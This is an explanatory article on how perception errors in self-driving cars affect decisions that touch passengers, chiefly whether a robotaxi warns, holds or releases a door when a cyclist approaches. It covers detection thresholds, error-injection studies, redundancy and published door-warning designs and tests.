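# Safety of self-driving cars under imperfect perception: door locking and other decisions that affect passengers

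## What a driverless car senses and what it decides for its passengers

A self-driving car uses sensors to record its surroundings and software to identify what is there, steer, accelerate and brake. A robotaxi is a self-driving car for hire with no driver on board. Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, opened its first public robotaxi service in 2020, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Waymo's *Same Driver, new vehicle* (2026) reports more than 20 million driverless trips in at least 11 cities by May 2026. A month later, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for driverless vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). All of these cars act on an estimate of what is around and inside them, and the estimate is sometimes wrong. An error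 can cause a collision or harm passengers in other ways, for instance when they want to get out.

Suppose a robotaxi has stopped in a traffic lane because a delivery van is blocking the kerb. A passenger in the back reaches for the door handle on the traffic side. A cyclist 20 metres behind is approaching at 6 metres a second and will reach the door in a little over three seconds. (These numbers are invented.) If the passenger opens the door now, the result will probably be a dooring, a collision between a road user and an opened car door. The scene is realistic. Waymo tells riders that its cars may stop in the road if the system judges that safest, and a lawsuit reported by road.cc alleges that a passenger of a Waymo in a San Francisco bike lane opened a door into a cyclist.

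### From sensors to control

The car senses its surroundings with cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras record colour and fine detail, which helps to tell a cyclist from a signpost, but they need light from the surroundings. Lidar sends out laser beams and builds a three-dimensional picture from the reflections. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed, including in the dark and in bad weather. Waymo (2026) says the sixth generation of its system also has microphones that pick up sirens and short-range lidars for situations where centimetres matter, such as driving next to cyclists or opening car doors. The company presents lidar and radar as the backup when a camera's view is limited. This is the manufacturer's own description, and it includes no error rates.

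*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) lays out the steps by which the classical design then processes the sensor data. Perception turns the data into a list of objects with positions and speeds. In this scene, the list includes a bicycle 20 metres back and slightly to the left, approaching at 6 metres a second. Prediction forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds. The bicycle will probably carry on straight and pass close to the left rear door. Planning chooses what the car should do. A moving car needs a path and a speed, but this one should stay where it is and do something about the door. Control converts the choice into commands, normally to the steering, throttle and brakes, and here to a lock, a chime or a screen.

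Newer systems blur these stages. In an "end-to-end" design, engineers train the stages together so that each learns to produce output that serves the final driving behaviour. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) stresses that this couples the stages but keeps the structure. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an intermediate design in which one component fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects, another predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car, and a separate onboard layer checks those paths. The division into perception, prediction, planning and control therefore remains useful for finding where an error began.

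### Who is driving

The engineering body SAE International publishes the scale of driving automation that most people in the field use. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines an automated driving system as the hardware and software that can together perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. The scale runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, driving without human help in all conditions that a human driver could manage. IIHS notes that Level 5 cars do not yet exist.

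The important boundary here is between driver assistance and Level 4. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a human driver must watch the road and step in when the system gets something wrong. General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2 systems. *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), SAE International's plain-language chart, states that "you are driving" at this level, even with your feet off the pedals. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, where IIHS places Waymo's cars, the system does all the driving within stated conditions and handles its own failures, so nobody has to be ready to take over.

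The final safeguard against a perception error depends on the car's level of automation. A Level 2 system returns control as soon as the driver asks for it. A Level 4 system may delay the handover, and SAE International allows designers to rule out human takeover if that lowers the risk of a crash. When something goes wrong, the Level 4 system must bring the car to a stable, stopped state, which the SAE standard calls a minimal risk condition. The car may stop at the side of the road, at a depot or in its current lane, where a passenger might try to get out next to moving traffic.

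### Missed detections and false alarms

A perception system can fail to report a cyclist who is there (a missed detection) or report one who is not (a false alarm). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the conditions for approving driverless vehicles in the EU, lists "false/missed detection" among the hazards that arise without any system fault.

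The two errors are linked because both depend on the same threshold. A detector gives each possible object a confidence score, and engineers choose the threshold above which an object counts as detected. The table gives invented results for a strict (high) threshold and a lenient (low) one, over 1,000 occasions when a passenger reaches for a door in traffic. A cyclist is actually approaching on 50 of them.

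| | A cyclist is approaching (50 occasions) | No cyclist is approaching (950 occasions) |
|---|---|---|
| **The system reports a cyclist** | Correct detection: 45 strict, 49 lenient | False alarm: 10 strict, 95 lenient |
| **The system reports nothing** | Missed detection: 5 strict, 1 lenient | Correct all-clear: 940 strict, 855 lenient |

The lenient setting reports four more cyclists but raises 85 more false alarms. There are so many because most of the 1,000 occasions have no cyclist in them, and each of these is a chance for a false alarm. About two in three alarms are now false. *Beyond Fixed Thresholds and Domain-Specific Benchmarks for Explainable Multi-Task Classification* (2026) explains the mechanism in general terms: a higher threshold makes a model more selective, which removes false positives but adds misses, and a lower one does the reverse. This trade-off holds for a given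 detector, but a better camera or a second type of sensor can reduce both errors at once.

In published tests of emergency braking, engineers have made opposite choices about this trade-off. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) tested a method that uses a camera to check radar detections, with the threshold deliberately set low. It confirmed 99.4% of the real obstacles, but a third of its confirmations were false. In the evening, when street lighting and reflective surfaces interfered with the camera check, nearly three quarters were false. A higher threshold would have prevented many of these false confirmations, but it would also have missed more obstacles than the researchers considered acceptable for emergency braking.

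The emergency brake in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) instead errs toward missing dangers. Its designers wanted few needless stops, so they made it wait for signs of danger in consecutive scans. In simulated crossing traffic, it braked needlessly in 799 of 71,497 harmless trials (1.1%), but braked in only 26,276 of 34,663 collisions that braking could have avoided (about 76%). The 1.1% is not comparable with the other study's false-alarm figure, which is a share of alarms rather than of harmless trials. The designers accept the 24% miss rate because this brake is a last resort, and they expect the main driving system to have already dealt with any road user who stays visible for several scans. Whether a threshold is sensible depends on what else could prevent an injury when the system errs, which at a car door is often only the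 passenger's glance over the shoulder.

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) proposes treating every pedestrian in the foreground of an image as safety-critical and looking for a threshold low enough that the detector misses none of them. If one exists, the guarantee covers only the images in the test set. Conditions on the road change, and *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a detector that erred mostly by missing objects when its developers tried it on a different collection of street images. A threshold tuned on familiar data does not guarantee any particular miss rate in fog.

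### What the human driver used to decide

Besides driving, a taxi driver makes decisions that directly affect passengers. In a robotaxi, these passenger-facing decisions fall to the automated driving system, remote staff or the passengers themselves.

A driverless car has to decide where to stop. A human driver can see the passenger and take requests, such as going a little further to avoid a puddle. Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs* warns riders that the car may drop them off in a store's parking lot rather than at the front door. Riders can change the destination or have the car pull over, but the software still has to find a place to stop.

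The car also decides when to release the doors. At pick-up, the rider unlocks the car with a tap in the app, according to Waymo's *Hailing your trip*. At drop-off, a human driver can check the mirror and tell the passenger to wait for a bicycle. Waymo's *Keeping riders and other road users safe with Safe Exit features* (2023) introduced a feature that uses the driving sensors to make this check and warns the rider by sound and on a screen.

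The clearest documented rule is about open doors. *Waymo Ditched Drivers, But It's Paying People To Close Robotaxi Doors* (Dnistran, 2025) reports that, for safety, a Waymo car does not move until all its doors are fully closed. But the Jaguars that then carried all of Waymo's public riders have doors without motors, so the car cannot close a door that someone has left open. During a large power outage in San Francisco, cars waited in intersections for remote assistance, and some riders gave up and left without shutting the door properly. Waymo pays gig workers in Los Angeles $20 to $24 to close a door. One tow operator freed a car by pulling a trapped seat belt out of the rear door. *Waymo turns to humans to close robotaxi doors to keep vehicles moving* (Min, 2026) reports that in Atlanta the company has tried alerting nearby delivery drivers instead, and that future Waymo cars are expected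 to close their own doors.

In this case, the car correctly sensed that its door was open and followed its rule as designed, but it still blocked the road. The same rule keeps a car in place while somebody outside holds a door open, which may strand a passenger who is being threatened. A human driver who sees a stranger pulling at the rear door can accelerate or edge around him. The software would first have to recognise the behaviour as hostile, and it would still have to avoid hitting the person.

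Last, someone has to decide when to call for help. A human driver would notice a passenger who has gone quiet and grey in the face. Waymo's riders can reach its support staff at any time, and if the system detects a collision, staff contact the rider and the company contacts the emergency services. Staff also call into the car if a rider has boarded but has not started the trip after some time. These arrangements depend on either an event the system can detect or a passenger able to press a button, so they may miss someone who faints during an otherwise uneventful ride.

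### The passenger as a second decision-maker

SAE International defines a passenger as a user with "no role in the operation of that vehicle". This is accurate for steering, because the passenger cannot see the planned path and has no wheel to turn, so the system alone decides where the car goes. The definition fits badly at the door, where the passenger has a hand on the handle, a reason to leave and some information of her own. She may have seen a cyclist that the sensors missed or smell smoke that no sensor has registered, but she may also be distracted by her phone.

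When a passenger tries to open the door, the car can warn her and leave the choice to her, obstruct her with a door hold that keeps the door shut for a moment or until something releases it, or obey and open the door. The effect of a perception error depends on which option the car uses. If the car obeys, a missed detection does harm only when the passenger also fails to look. If the car obstructs, a false alarm keeps her inside, which is usually a nuisance but is dangerous if the cabin is filling with smoke. A warning falls between the two, and its value depends on whether she believes it. Designers also can't assume that the car and the passenger will make mistakes independently. An unlit bicycle at night is hard for both a camera and a person to see, and a passenger who has come to rely on the warnings may stop looking.

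When a driverless car cannot reliably detect what is on the road ahead, it can slow down and stop, which is usually safer. There is also no similar fallback for the door. In the cyclist example, the car has already stopped. Keeping the door shut is safer if the cyclist is real and nothing is wrong in the cabin, but opening it is safer if there is a fire and no one is coming.

The European Commission's regulation, as adopted in 2022, addresses this conflict in two clauses on emergencies. One requires automatically operated doors to unlock by themselves when it is safe to do so, so the decision depends on the system's estimate of the surroundings. The other requires that passengers have a way out of a stationary vehicle, through the doors or an emergency exit, and does not include the safety condition.

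## How a perception error becomes a wrong action

The planner works from the list of objects that perception passes to it. If the list is wrong, the planner can follow its rules perfectly and still choose a dangerous action. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) divides sensing errors into missed objects, "ghost" objects, wrong measurements and wrong interpretations. An object can also disappear from the list for some frames and come back, in which case the length of the gap matters most.

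### What the planner does with each error

If perception misses the cyclist behind the stopped robotaxi, the planner receives a list of detected objects without the cyclist, so the car gives no warning and lets the door open. A moving car that missed a road user would hold its speed, or pull into a gap that another vehicle is about to fill. Later stages can't easily repair this error, because the list is the same whether the cyclist was missed or was never there. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of Waymo cars failing to detect chains and poles.

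If the perception system detects a cyclist who isn't there, the planner warns the passenger or holds the door shut unnecessarily. If the car is moving, the planner brakes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this is dangerous when the car is going fast and another car is behind it.

Misclassification causes harm by making the prediction wrong. If the system detects the cyclist but labels the object a parked bicycle, it predicts that the object will stay still, and the planner releases the door. Labelling the cyclist a motorcyclist would probably do no harm here, because the door should stay shut for either one.

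A small error in an object's position can be just as serious. If the estimate puts the cyclist a metre too far to the left, the planner may calculate that the door will not reach the cyclist's path. In a motorway example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a car travelling at 30 metres a second has a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. If that vehicle is in the car's own lane and there is no time to change lanes, the car must immediately start braking at 3 metres per second squared or more. If the vehicle is at the side of the road, the car does not need to brake hard. The two positions are 5 metres apart, so an error of only 3.3% of the distance is enough to confuse them.

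Repeated misplacement also corrupts the speed estimate. *The missing link* (2021) describes how this can cause a self-driving car to misjudge an oncoming car's speed and make a hazardous left turn. In the door example, suppose the estimated position falls another 30 centimetres behind the true one every tenth of a second. The cyclist then seems to approach at 3 metres a second instead of 6, and the planner calculates that the cyclist will arrive in almost seven seconds instead of a little over three.

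### One frame or two seconds

A camera running at 30 frames a second takes a picture every 33 milliseconds, and the cyclist moves 20 centimetres in that time. If the detector misses the cyclist in one frame, tracking software can usually fill the gap by assuming the cyclist kept moving at the last known speed. The planner can also correct its decision almost at once. In the system described by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, the planner recomputes its decision every 100 milliseconds, and they note that missing a slower vehicle 100 metres ahead for one cycle makes no noticeable difference to the ride.

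In two seconds, the cyclist covers 12 of the 20 metres to the door. By then, the tracking software may have removed the cyclist from its list of tracked objects. It has to remove objects it no longer detects at some point, or vehicles that turned off long ago would stay on the list. If the cyclist reappears on the list at this point, the passenger has 1.3 seconds to hear a warning, understand it and stop pushing the door.

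*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that a sensor that identifies an object in 59 out of 60 frames should not count as having failed if the lapse has no effect on safety. That is reasonable, but whether a lapse affects safety depends on the planner as well as the sensor. If the car releases the door after a single frame in which it detects no cyclist, one missed detection at the wrong moment is enough to cause a dooring. Requiring several such frames in a row removes most of this risk, though the passenger has to wait slightly longer. Requiring several frames with a cyclist before giving a warning filters out brief false detections, but it also delays real warnings, which increases the risk.

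### Why a benchmark score is not a probability of harm

Suppose, as an invented example, that a test set contains 60 cyclists, each visible for 60 frames (two seconds), and a detector misses 60 of the 3,600 views. It scores 98.3% no matter how the misses are distributed. If it missed each cyclist once, tracking would probably bridge every gap, but if all 60 misses were of the same cyclist, it would fail to detect that person for the full two seconds.

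Long gaps are also more likely than the score suggests. Consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so whatever hid the cyclist in one frame will probably hide the cyclist in the next. If misses were independent from frame to frame, 60 in a row would almost never happen. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, allow for this dependence when they estimate how much test data a car needs. They count a new frame only after the car has moved between 1 and 10 metres, so a car waiting in traffic would add no new frames.

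A detector's error causes harm only if a hazard is present, the error lasts long enough to matter, the planner chooses a wrong action because of it, and nobody else prevents the collision in time. The probability of harm is the product of the probabilities of these four events, each conditional on the earlier ones. A detector's score on a frame-by-frame benchmark measures only part of one of these probabilities. *The missing link* proposes that engineers identify the patterns of frame errors that make up a dangerous sequence, then use the probabilities of those patterns to calculate an upper limit on the probability of the sequence.

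### Injecting errors into a simulated car

Nascimento and colleagues studied the later steps by skipping the sensors and corrupting the object list directly. In their simulation, a driverless car starts 250 metres from an intersection without traffic lights. Five cars with right of way approach on the cross street at up to 54 km/h. The planner looks for a gap between them and adjusts the driverless car's speed to arrive in the middle of it. The researchers ran 8,695 crossings without injected errors and 9,661 in which their software could inject one. Both sets included ordinary sensor noise. Without injection, about one crossing in a hundred ended in a collision, and the car's minimum distance from the nearest crossing vehicle averaged 8.62 metres.

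| Injected error | Odds of a collision, compared with no injection | Loss of minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| Real car missed | 5.2 times | 1.42 m |
| Part of the view blocked | 4.9 times | 1.85 m |
| View rotated by 5° to 25° | 2.5 times | 1.72 m |
| Phantom car added | 2.2 times | 1.60 m |
| Information delayed | 1.8 times | 1.11 m |
| Distances scaled up or down | 1.5 times (not significant) | 1.52 m |

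Position errors reduced the minimum distance by 1.69 metres, recognition errors (missed cars, false detections and blocked views) by 1.62 metres, and delays by 1.11 metres. Recognition errors raised the odds of a collision the most, to 4.1 times the baseline, compared with 2.4 times for position errors.

The averages hide large differences. Rotating the view 25° to the right made the odds of a collision seven times as high, while rotating it 25° to the left had no significant effect. Hiding or inventing the first crossing car raised the odds sixfold, but doing the same with the third car cut them to about a quarter of the baseline. The researchers think this reflects the layout and timing of their scenario. A benchmark could easily give the same penalty to a harmful error and a harmless one.

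Timing mattered, as the cyclist example suggests. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect on the odds of a collision, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled them. Errors set to last a whole run raised the odds to 3.9 times the baseline, compared with 2.3 times for errors that flickered on and off.

Fault rates of 1% and 5% had no significant effect on collisions, while a rate of 10% multiplied the odds of a collision by 2.4 and a rate of 50% multiplied them by 8.5. These results do not show that a 5% fault rate is safe. For persistent errors, the rate was the chance that a run contained any error at all, so at 1% only about ten runs in a thousand did. For flickering errors, the software decided at random every 14.5 milliseconds whether an error was present, so at 1% nearly all of them lasted only one cycle.

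The distance figures also have a problem. Across the five fault rates, only about 18% of the runs assigned a persistent error should have contained one, yet the average minimum distance over all these runs fell by 1.73 metres. If the error-free runs had matched the baseline, the average could have fallen by at most 1.6 metres, even if the distance had dropped to zero in every run with an error. Something else must therefore have differed between these runs and the baseline runs. The collision results seem more reliable because they return to about the baseline at low fault rates, as they should. But they come from one intersection and a deliberately simple planner, and Nascimento and colleagues warn against generalising the size of the effects beyond that setting.

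### A model of a year's driving

In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) study how often failures would lead to an accident over thousands of hours. In their model, a car moves at random between eight states: at an intersection or between intersections, faster or slower than 15 metres a second, and with or without a hazard that requires braking. They used recordings of human drivers to estimate how often cars move between these states. When a hazard appears, perception either detects it at once or overlooks it for a while. The driving policy (the planner and any safety monitors) then responds correctly or fails. With the rates they use, an overlooked hazard goes undetected for an average of 0.8 to 2.9 seconds, depending on the state.

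The analysis first let only one component fail at a time. With a perfect driving policy and a perception system that overlooked 1 hazard in 1,000, the probability of a serious accident within 9,100 hours (just over a year of non-stop driving) was 0.1%. With perfect perception and a policy failure rate of 10⁻⁵, it was 1.2%. These results don't yet show which component matters more, because perception failures are measured per hazard and policy failures over time.

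In the more informative experiments, the policy's failure rate depended on when perception detected the hazard. The rate was 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁵ after timely detection and between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³ after late detection. The probability of overlooking a hazard ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴. The ten results fell into two tight groups, one for each failure rate after timely detection. The failure rate after late detection barely affected the results.

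In one experiment, perception detected 1 hazard in 10,000 late, and the policy failed at a rate of 10⁻³ after late detection and 10⁻⁵ otherwise. Late detection made failure a hundred times as likely, but it was so rare that it added only about 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ to the overall failure rate. Hazards detected on time added almost 10⁻⁵, about a hundred times as much.

This result depends heavily on the inputs. Popov and colleagues call miss rates of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 "very optimistic". If perception overlooked 1 hazard in 100 and the other rates stayed the same, the two contributions would be equal. The combined experiments also assume that perception eventually detects every hazard, and that no accident happens before it does.

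### Why the two results differ

The simulation and the hazard model give different results partly because they measure different things. Nascimento and colleagues injected errors on purpose, with a probability of up to 50% per run or per processing cycle, to find out how dangerous each kind of error is. In their simulation, missing a car makes a collision about five times as likely. Popov and colleagues weighted the danger of each error by how often it occurs, and in their hazard model perception failures hardly affect the total. An error that is very dangerous each time can still cause few accidents if it is rare enough. The errors also differed in duration. A car missed in the simulation could stay missed for the whole crossing, whereas in the hazard model's combined experiments the error always ended before it could do harm.

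That last assumption does not suit a car door, because the cyclist arrives in 3.3 seconds whether or not perception has recovered. For illustration, overlooked cyclists could be assumed to stay overlooked for as long as the slow-speed hazards in the model last, which averages 1.6 seconds between intersections and 2.9 seconds at them. About one in eight would still be undetected on reaching the door with the shorter average, and about one in three with the longer. The choice at the door is also simpler than driving through traffic, so the policy probably has fewer ways to fail. For both reasons, perception errors should account for a larger share of the risk at the door than in the hazard model.

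### Redundancy and shared causes

The usual remedy for missed detections is a second, separate way to detect the same thing. Suppose a car has two channels, such as a camera and a radar, each with its own software, and reports a cyclist if either channel does. For illustration, assume each channel misses 1 cyclist in 1,000. Out of 10 million approaching cyclists, the camera misses 10,000. If the radar's misses are independent of the camera's, the radar misses 1 in 1,000 of those, so ten cyclists go undetected, a joint miss rate of 1 in 1,000,000.

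Suppose that a tenth of each channel's misses come from a cause that makes both channels fail at once, known as a common-cause failure. Of the 10,000 cyclists that the camera misses, the radar now misses 1,000 for the shared reason and about eight by coincidence. The joint miss rate is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times worse than if the channels failed independently. Improving the channels helps little if the shared cause remains, because eliminating all eight coincidental misses would still leave the 1,000 shared ones.

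In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that redundancy could greatly reduce the testing needed to show that a car's sensing is safe. Their target was one safety-critical sensing error per billion hours. Demonstrating that rate directly would take more than a billion hours of driving, or a year's driving by 3.3 million cars. They proposed three separately engineered subsystems that decide by majority whether a situation is dangerous. If each errs with probability *p*, the majority misses a danger with probability at most 3*cp*², where *c* measures how far the subsystems depart from independence (*c* = 1 if they are independent). Because *p* is squared, each subsystem needs about 100,000 test examples instead of a billion.

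They argued that *c* should be small because different sensors have different weaknesses. Radar works in bad weather but can make errors around irrelevant metal objects, which rarely cause problems for a camera. Fog tends to make a camera miss objects and a lidar detect objects that aren't there.

In the example with the shared cause, however, *c* is 100, and *c* grows as the channels improve. If each channel misses only 1 cyclist in 100,000 but a tenth of the misses still have a shared cause, *c* is 10,000. The 2017 argument therefore holds only if shared misses fall much faster than other misses. If each channel becomes a hundred times better, shared misses must become ten thousand times rarer.

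Later evidence suggests that this is hard to achieve. Gottschalk and colleagues approximate the joint failure rate of two equally good channels as *ρp* + *p*², where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0.1 gives the 1 in 10,000 above. They trained pairs of neural networks to recognise handwritten letters or small photographs. Even when the two networks had different training data, designs and starting values, their errors correlated at about 0.6. At that correlation, a second channel would catch only about 40% of the first one's misses. Special training could reduce the correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse.

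These were simple image tasks, and the researchers say the results do not carry over directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ far more from one another. Their statistical objection is more general. To prove from data that the correlation is low enough, engineers would need roughly as many test examples as they would to test the whole system directly. Most of the reduction in test data promised in 2017 therefore disappears unless there are other good grounds for assuming independence.

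Using sensors that work on different physical principles can reduce the risk that they fail together, but not eliminate it. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of a stationary object that radar and lidar may both fail to recognise, because their algorithms sometimes have difficulty telling it from the background. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) catalogues faults that can affect cameras, lidar and radar alike, including mud on the protective covers, vibration that shifts the sensors relative to one another, and software that loses frames or puts them in the wrong order. Some shared causes affect many cars at once, such as an outage that stops much of a fleet.

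*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* describes the traditional design, in which camera, radar and lidar data go into a single model of the surroundings. Although the sensors overlap, the model depends on all of them working properly, so mud on one lens can make it wrong. Separate channels that can each support safe driving alone are closer to being independent than sensors that feed a single model.

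The same arithmetic applies to the passenger's glance over the shoulder. If the car misses 1 cyclist in 1,000 and the passenger overlooks 1 in 10, neither notices 1 in 10,000 if their errors are independent. But if the passenger overlooks half of the cyclists that the car misses, for instance because they are unlit, neither notices 1 in 2,000.

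## The door decision: open, warn or hold shut

Dooring was a problem long before self-driving cars. When Waymo introduced its door warning in 2023, it cited San Francisco's transport agency, which ranks dooring second among the kinds of collision that injure or kill people. Waymo does not make clear whether the ranking covers all collisions or only those involving cyclists. *Germany's 'dooring' proposal* (2026), by the vehicle test equipment maker AB Dynamics, attributes 3% of cycling accidents in Germany to dooring. From that share, the company calculates more than 20 deaths and about 290 serious injuries a year. These figures are rough because Germany's official statistics have no category for dooring. The share can be higher in cities, with dooring accounting for 8% of cyclist injuries in London, nearly 12% in Toronto and nearly 20% in Chicago in 2011.

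To prevent a dooring, a car has to detect an approaching road user, predict their path, estimate whether it will cross the space the door and passenger are about to occupy, and then act.

### From detection to a locked door

*Passenger Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles* (ElShenawy and Mandi, 2023) sets out these steps in a flow chart. It is US patent 11,548,442, which General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, applied for in 2020. It describes the logic in unusual detail, but a patent does not show that anyone has put the idea into use.

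As the car nears the drop-off point, its sensors check for approaching objects. If they find none, the car unlocks the doors. If they detect an object, the car predicts the object's path by extending its current motion and estimating how it will react to its surroundings. If the object is predicted to enter the "exit zone" while the passenger is in it, the car warns the passenger, locks the doors, or does both. Otherwise, it unlocks the doors.

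The exit zone covers everywhere the passenger may be between opening the door and reaching a safe place such as the pavement, so it is larger than the arc of the door. Each side of the car has its own zone, which varies in size. A motorcycle travelling at 45 miles an hour requires a larger zone than a jogger. The car also enlarges the zone when it detects that children are about to get out, because they may run.

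A collision requires the road user and the passenger to be in the zone at the same time, so the car also has to estimate how long the passenger will take. Suppose a passenger occupies the zone from one second after the doors unlock until eight seconds after. The cyclist 20 metres back, riding at 6 metres a second, arrives after 3.3 seconds, so the car should warn the passenger or hold the door shut. A cyclist 60 metres back at the same speed arrives after ten seconds, when the passenger has left the zone. But if the passenger is on crutches and needs 12 seconds, the more distant cyclist is a danger too. The car could track that cyclist perfectly and still release the door at the wrong moment because it underestimated how long the passenger would take.

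Enlarging the zone, like lowering a detection threshold, catches more dangerous approaches but also more harmless ones. Beside a busy bike lane, a large zone might never be empty. ElShenawy and Mandi suggest that the car ask the passenger to use the other door when there is a long stream of cyclists.

The inventors describe more than one way to time the lock. The car can warn first and lock only if the passenger still tries to open the door, perhaps because she is deaf and did not hear the alarm. The inventors point out that the car may fail to notice the attempt, so they also describe a version that locks the doors whether or not the car has detected one. That version locks people in far more often, including those who were only sitting and looking at their phones.

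Both "no" answers in the flow chart lead to unlocked doors, so the doors will be unlocked if the car misses a cyclist, or detects one but wrongly expects them to turn off. A false alarm can lock the doors, and the patent describes no emergency release. ElShenawy and Mandi mention that a passenger might override a "constraint", but their example is a restriction on where the car may drive.

### Warnings, holds and powered doors

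Waymo's Safe Exit only warns riders. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), which gave California's public utilities regulator an updated safety plan, describes an alert that comes when the rider opens the door and the car has detected a cyclist, scooter or other road user approaching. An icon on the roof shows people outside that somebody is getting out. The plan describes no door hold, and it calls checking for other road users before opening the door "always prudent". Waymo tested the alerts on employees and selected riders, but its descriptions include no figures for how many cyclists the system detects or how many riders stop when warned.

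The timing of such an alert matters as much as the detection. If the sound comes only after the door starts to move, a passenger who needs a second to react may already have pushed the door into the lane. A light that comes on earlier gives the passenger more time to react, if they are looking at it.

Some ordinary cars also hold the door shut. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, rewards this in a voluntary test. Its Australasian counterpart, ANCAP, began assessing the same kinds of feature in 2023, according to RACQ's *ANCAP adds car safety testing to protect bike, scooter riders*. CarAdvice's *‘Door exit’ cyclist detection technology joins five-star safety criteria* describes what could earn credit under those rules: a light that the occupant can see when looking towards the front side window, a sound or vibration, or "retention", which means physically keeping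 the door shut. Retention can use a delay in the lock or a two-stage handle, which would let a determined passenger out after a further action.

In Euro NCAP's current test, as AB Dynamics describes it, a dummy cyclist passes about 1 metre from the side of a stationary car at 10 to 20 km/h. A person inside operates the door, timed so that it would collide with the cyclist if the car did not intervene. At 20 km/h, the cyclist may be up to 1.4 metres out of position at that moment, a distance it covers in about a quarter of a second. Racelogic, another maker of test equipment, describes the procedure as two tests. In the information test, nobody touches the handle and the car only has to show a cue, such as a steady light. In the retention test, the person operates the handle while the cyclist is within a set range, and the cue must flash. The car earns points for detecting the cyclist and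 warning within the prescribed range, and more points if its doors lock temporarily.

Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Low Speed Collisions Protocol* (2026) requires the laboratory to record when the warning light comes on, when the warning sound starts, when the person operates the handle and when the door opens. Engineers can use these times to work out whether the warning came before the person operated the handle and how long the car held the door shut.

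Every run of this scenario includes a cyclist, so the test cannot measure how often a car would hold a door shut when nothing is approaching. The protocol's default conditions are also easy for sensors, with dry weather, visibility of more than a kilometre and no stray objects nearby. The 2023 Australasian version was harder in one respect, because it placed another parked car 2 metres behind the test car, where it could block the view of the approaching cyclist. The protocol's timings refer to the driver's door, but robotaxi passengers often sit in the back. A car could do well in this test and still fail to detect a scooter passing a rear door at night.

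Germany's transport ministry intends to make door warnings compulsory, possibly with a function that briefly blocks the door. Germany and China are leading United Nations workshops on the subject, but AB Dynamics reported in June 2026 that no UN regulation yet required such systems.

Powered doors go further, because the car opens them. Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi whose doors swing upward, began paid service in Austin on 4 September 2026. The most detailed account of its doors is Basenor's *How the Tesla Cybercab Knows Exactly When to Open Its Doors* (2026). Basenor, which sells Tesla accessories, pieced the account together from posts on X and code in Tesla's app. It notes that Tesla has not officially described the design, so the details are tentative. Reportedly, the door opens by itself as the rider walks up, and a vision system checks the door's path before and during the movement.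 If a pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle is in the way, the door stays shut. A passenger can still open it slowly by holding down a control, or use a mechanical release in an emergency.

An upward-swinging door takes up less of the lane beside the car, but the passenger still has to step into that lane. Euro NCAP likewise counts a collision between a cyclist and a person getting out through a sliding door as a dooring.

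The designs respond differently when perception is wrong.

| Design | Cyclist missed | Cyclist reported who is not there |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only (Waymo's Safe Exit) | No alert, and the passenger can open the door | A needless alert, but the passenger can leave |
| Temporary hold (ordinary cars) | The door opens normally | A short wait or an extra action at the handle |
| Automatic lock (Cruise patent) | The car unlocks the doors | The passenger stays inside until the estimate changes |
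| Powered door (Cybercab, as reported) | The car may itself open the door into the cyclist's path | The door stays shut until the passenger overrides it |

Failing to detect a cyclist is most dangerous with a powered door, because at pick-up nobody has a hand on the door or a reason to look behind. But a motor can open the door more slowly than a person in a hurry usually would, and stop it halfway if the sensors detect the cyclist late.

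A hold improves on a warning only when the car has detected the cyclist and the passenger ignores the alert. As an invented example, suppose passengers reach for the door on 1,000 occasions when a cyclist is about to pass. The car fails to detect 20 of the cyclists, one in five warned passengers opens the door anyway, and passengers who get no warning open it without looking. With warnings alone, 216 doors open into a cyclist's path, 20 because of missed detections and 196 because of ignored alerts. With a reliable hold, only the 20 remain. Better detection makes little difference to the total while passengers can still open the door after a warning. Halving the number of missed cyclists would reduce the total from 216 to 208 with warnings alone, and from 20 to 10 with a hold.

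This comparison favours the hold because every occasion has a cyclist in it. On all the others, a hold can only cost something.

### When a hold is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that the door, or the passenger getting out, collides with somebody if the car lets the door open now. Let *H* be the loss from such a collision and *D* the expected loss from holding the door shut. Opening the door has an expected loss of *pH*, so the car should hold it shut when *pH* > *D*, or equivalently when *p* > *D*/*H*.

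Suppose a needless wait does 1 unit of harm and a collision does 1,000 on average, counting everything from a bruise to a death. (All the harm values and probabilities here are invented.) The car should then hold the door shut whenever *p* is above 0.1%. At that threshold, 999 of every 1,000 holds would be unnecessary, but together they would do only about as much harm as the one collision prevented.

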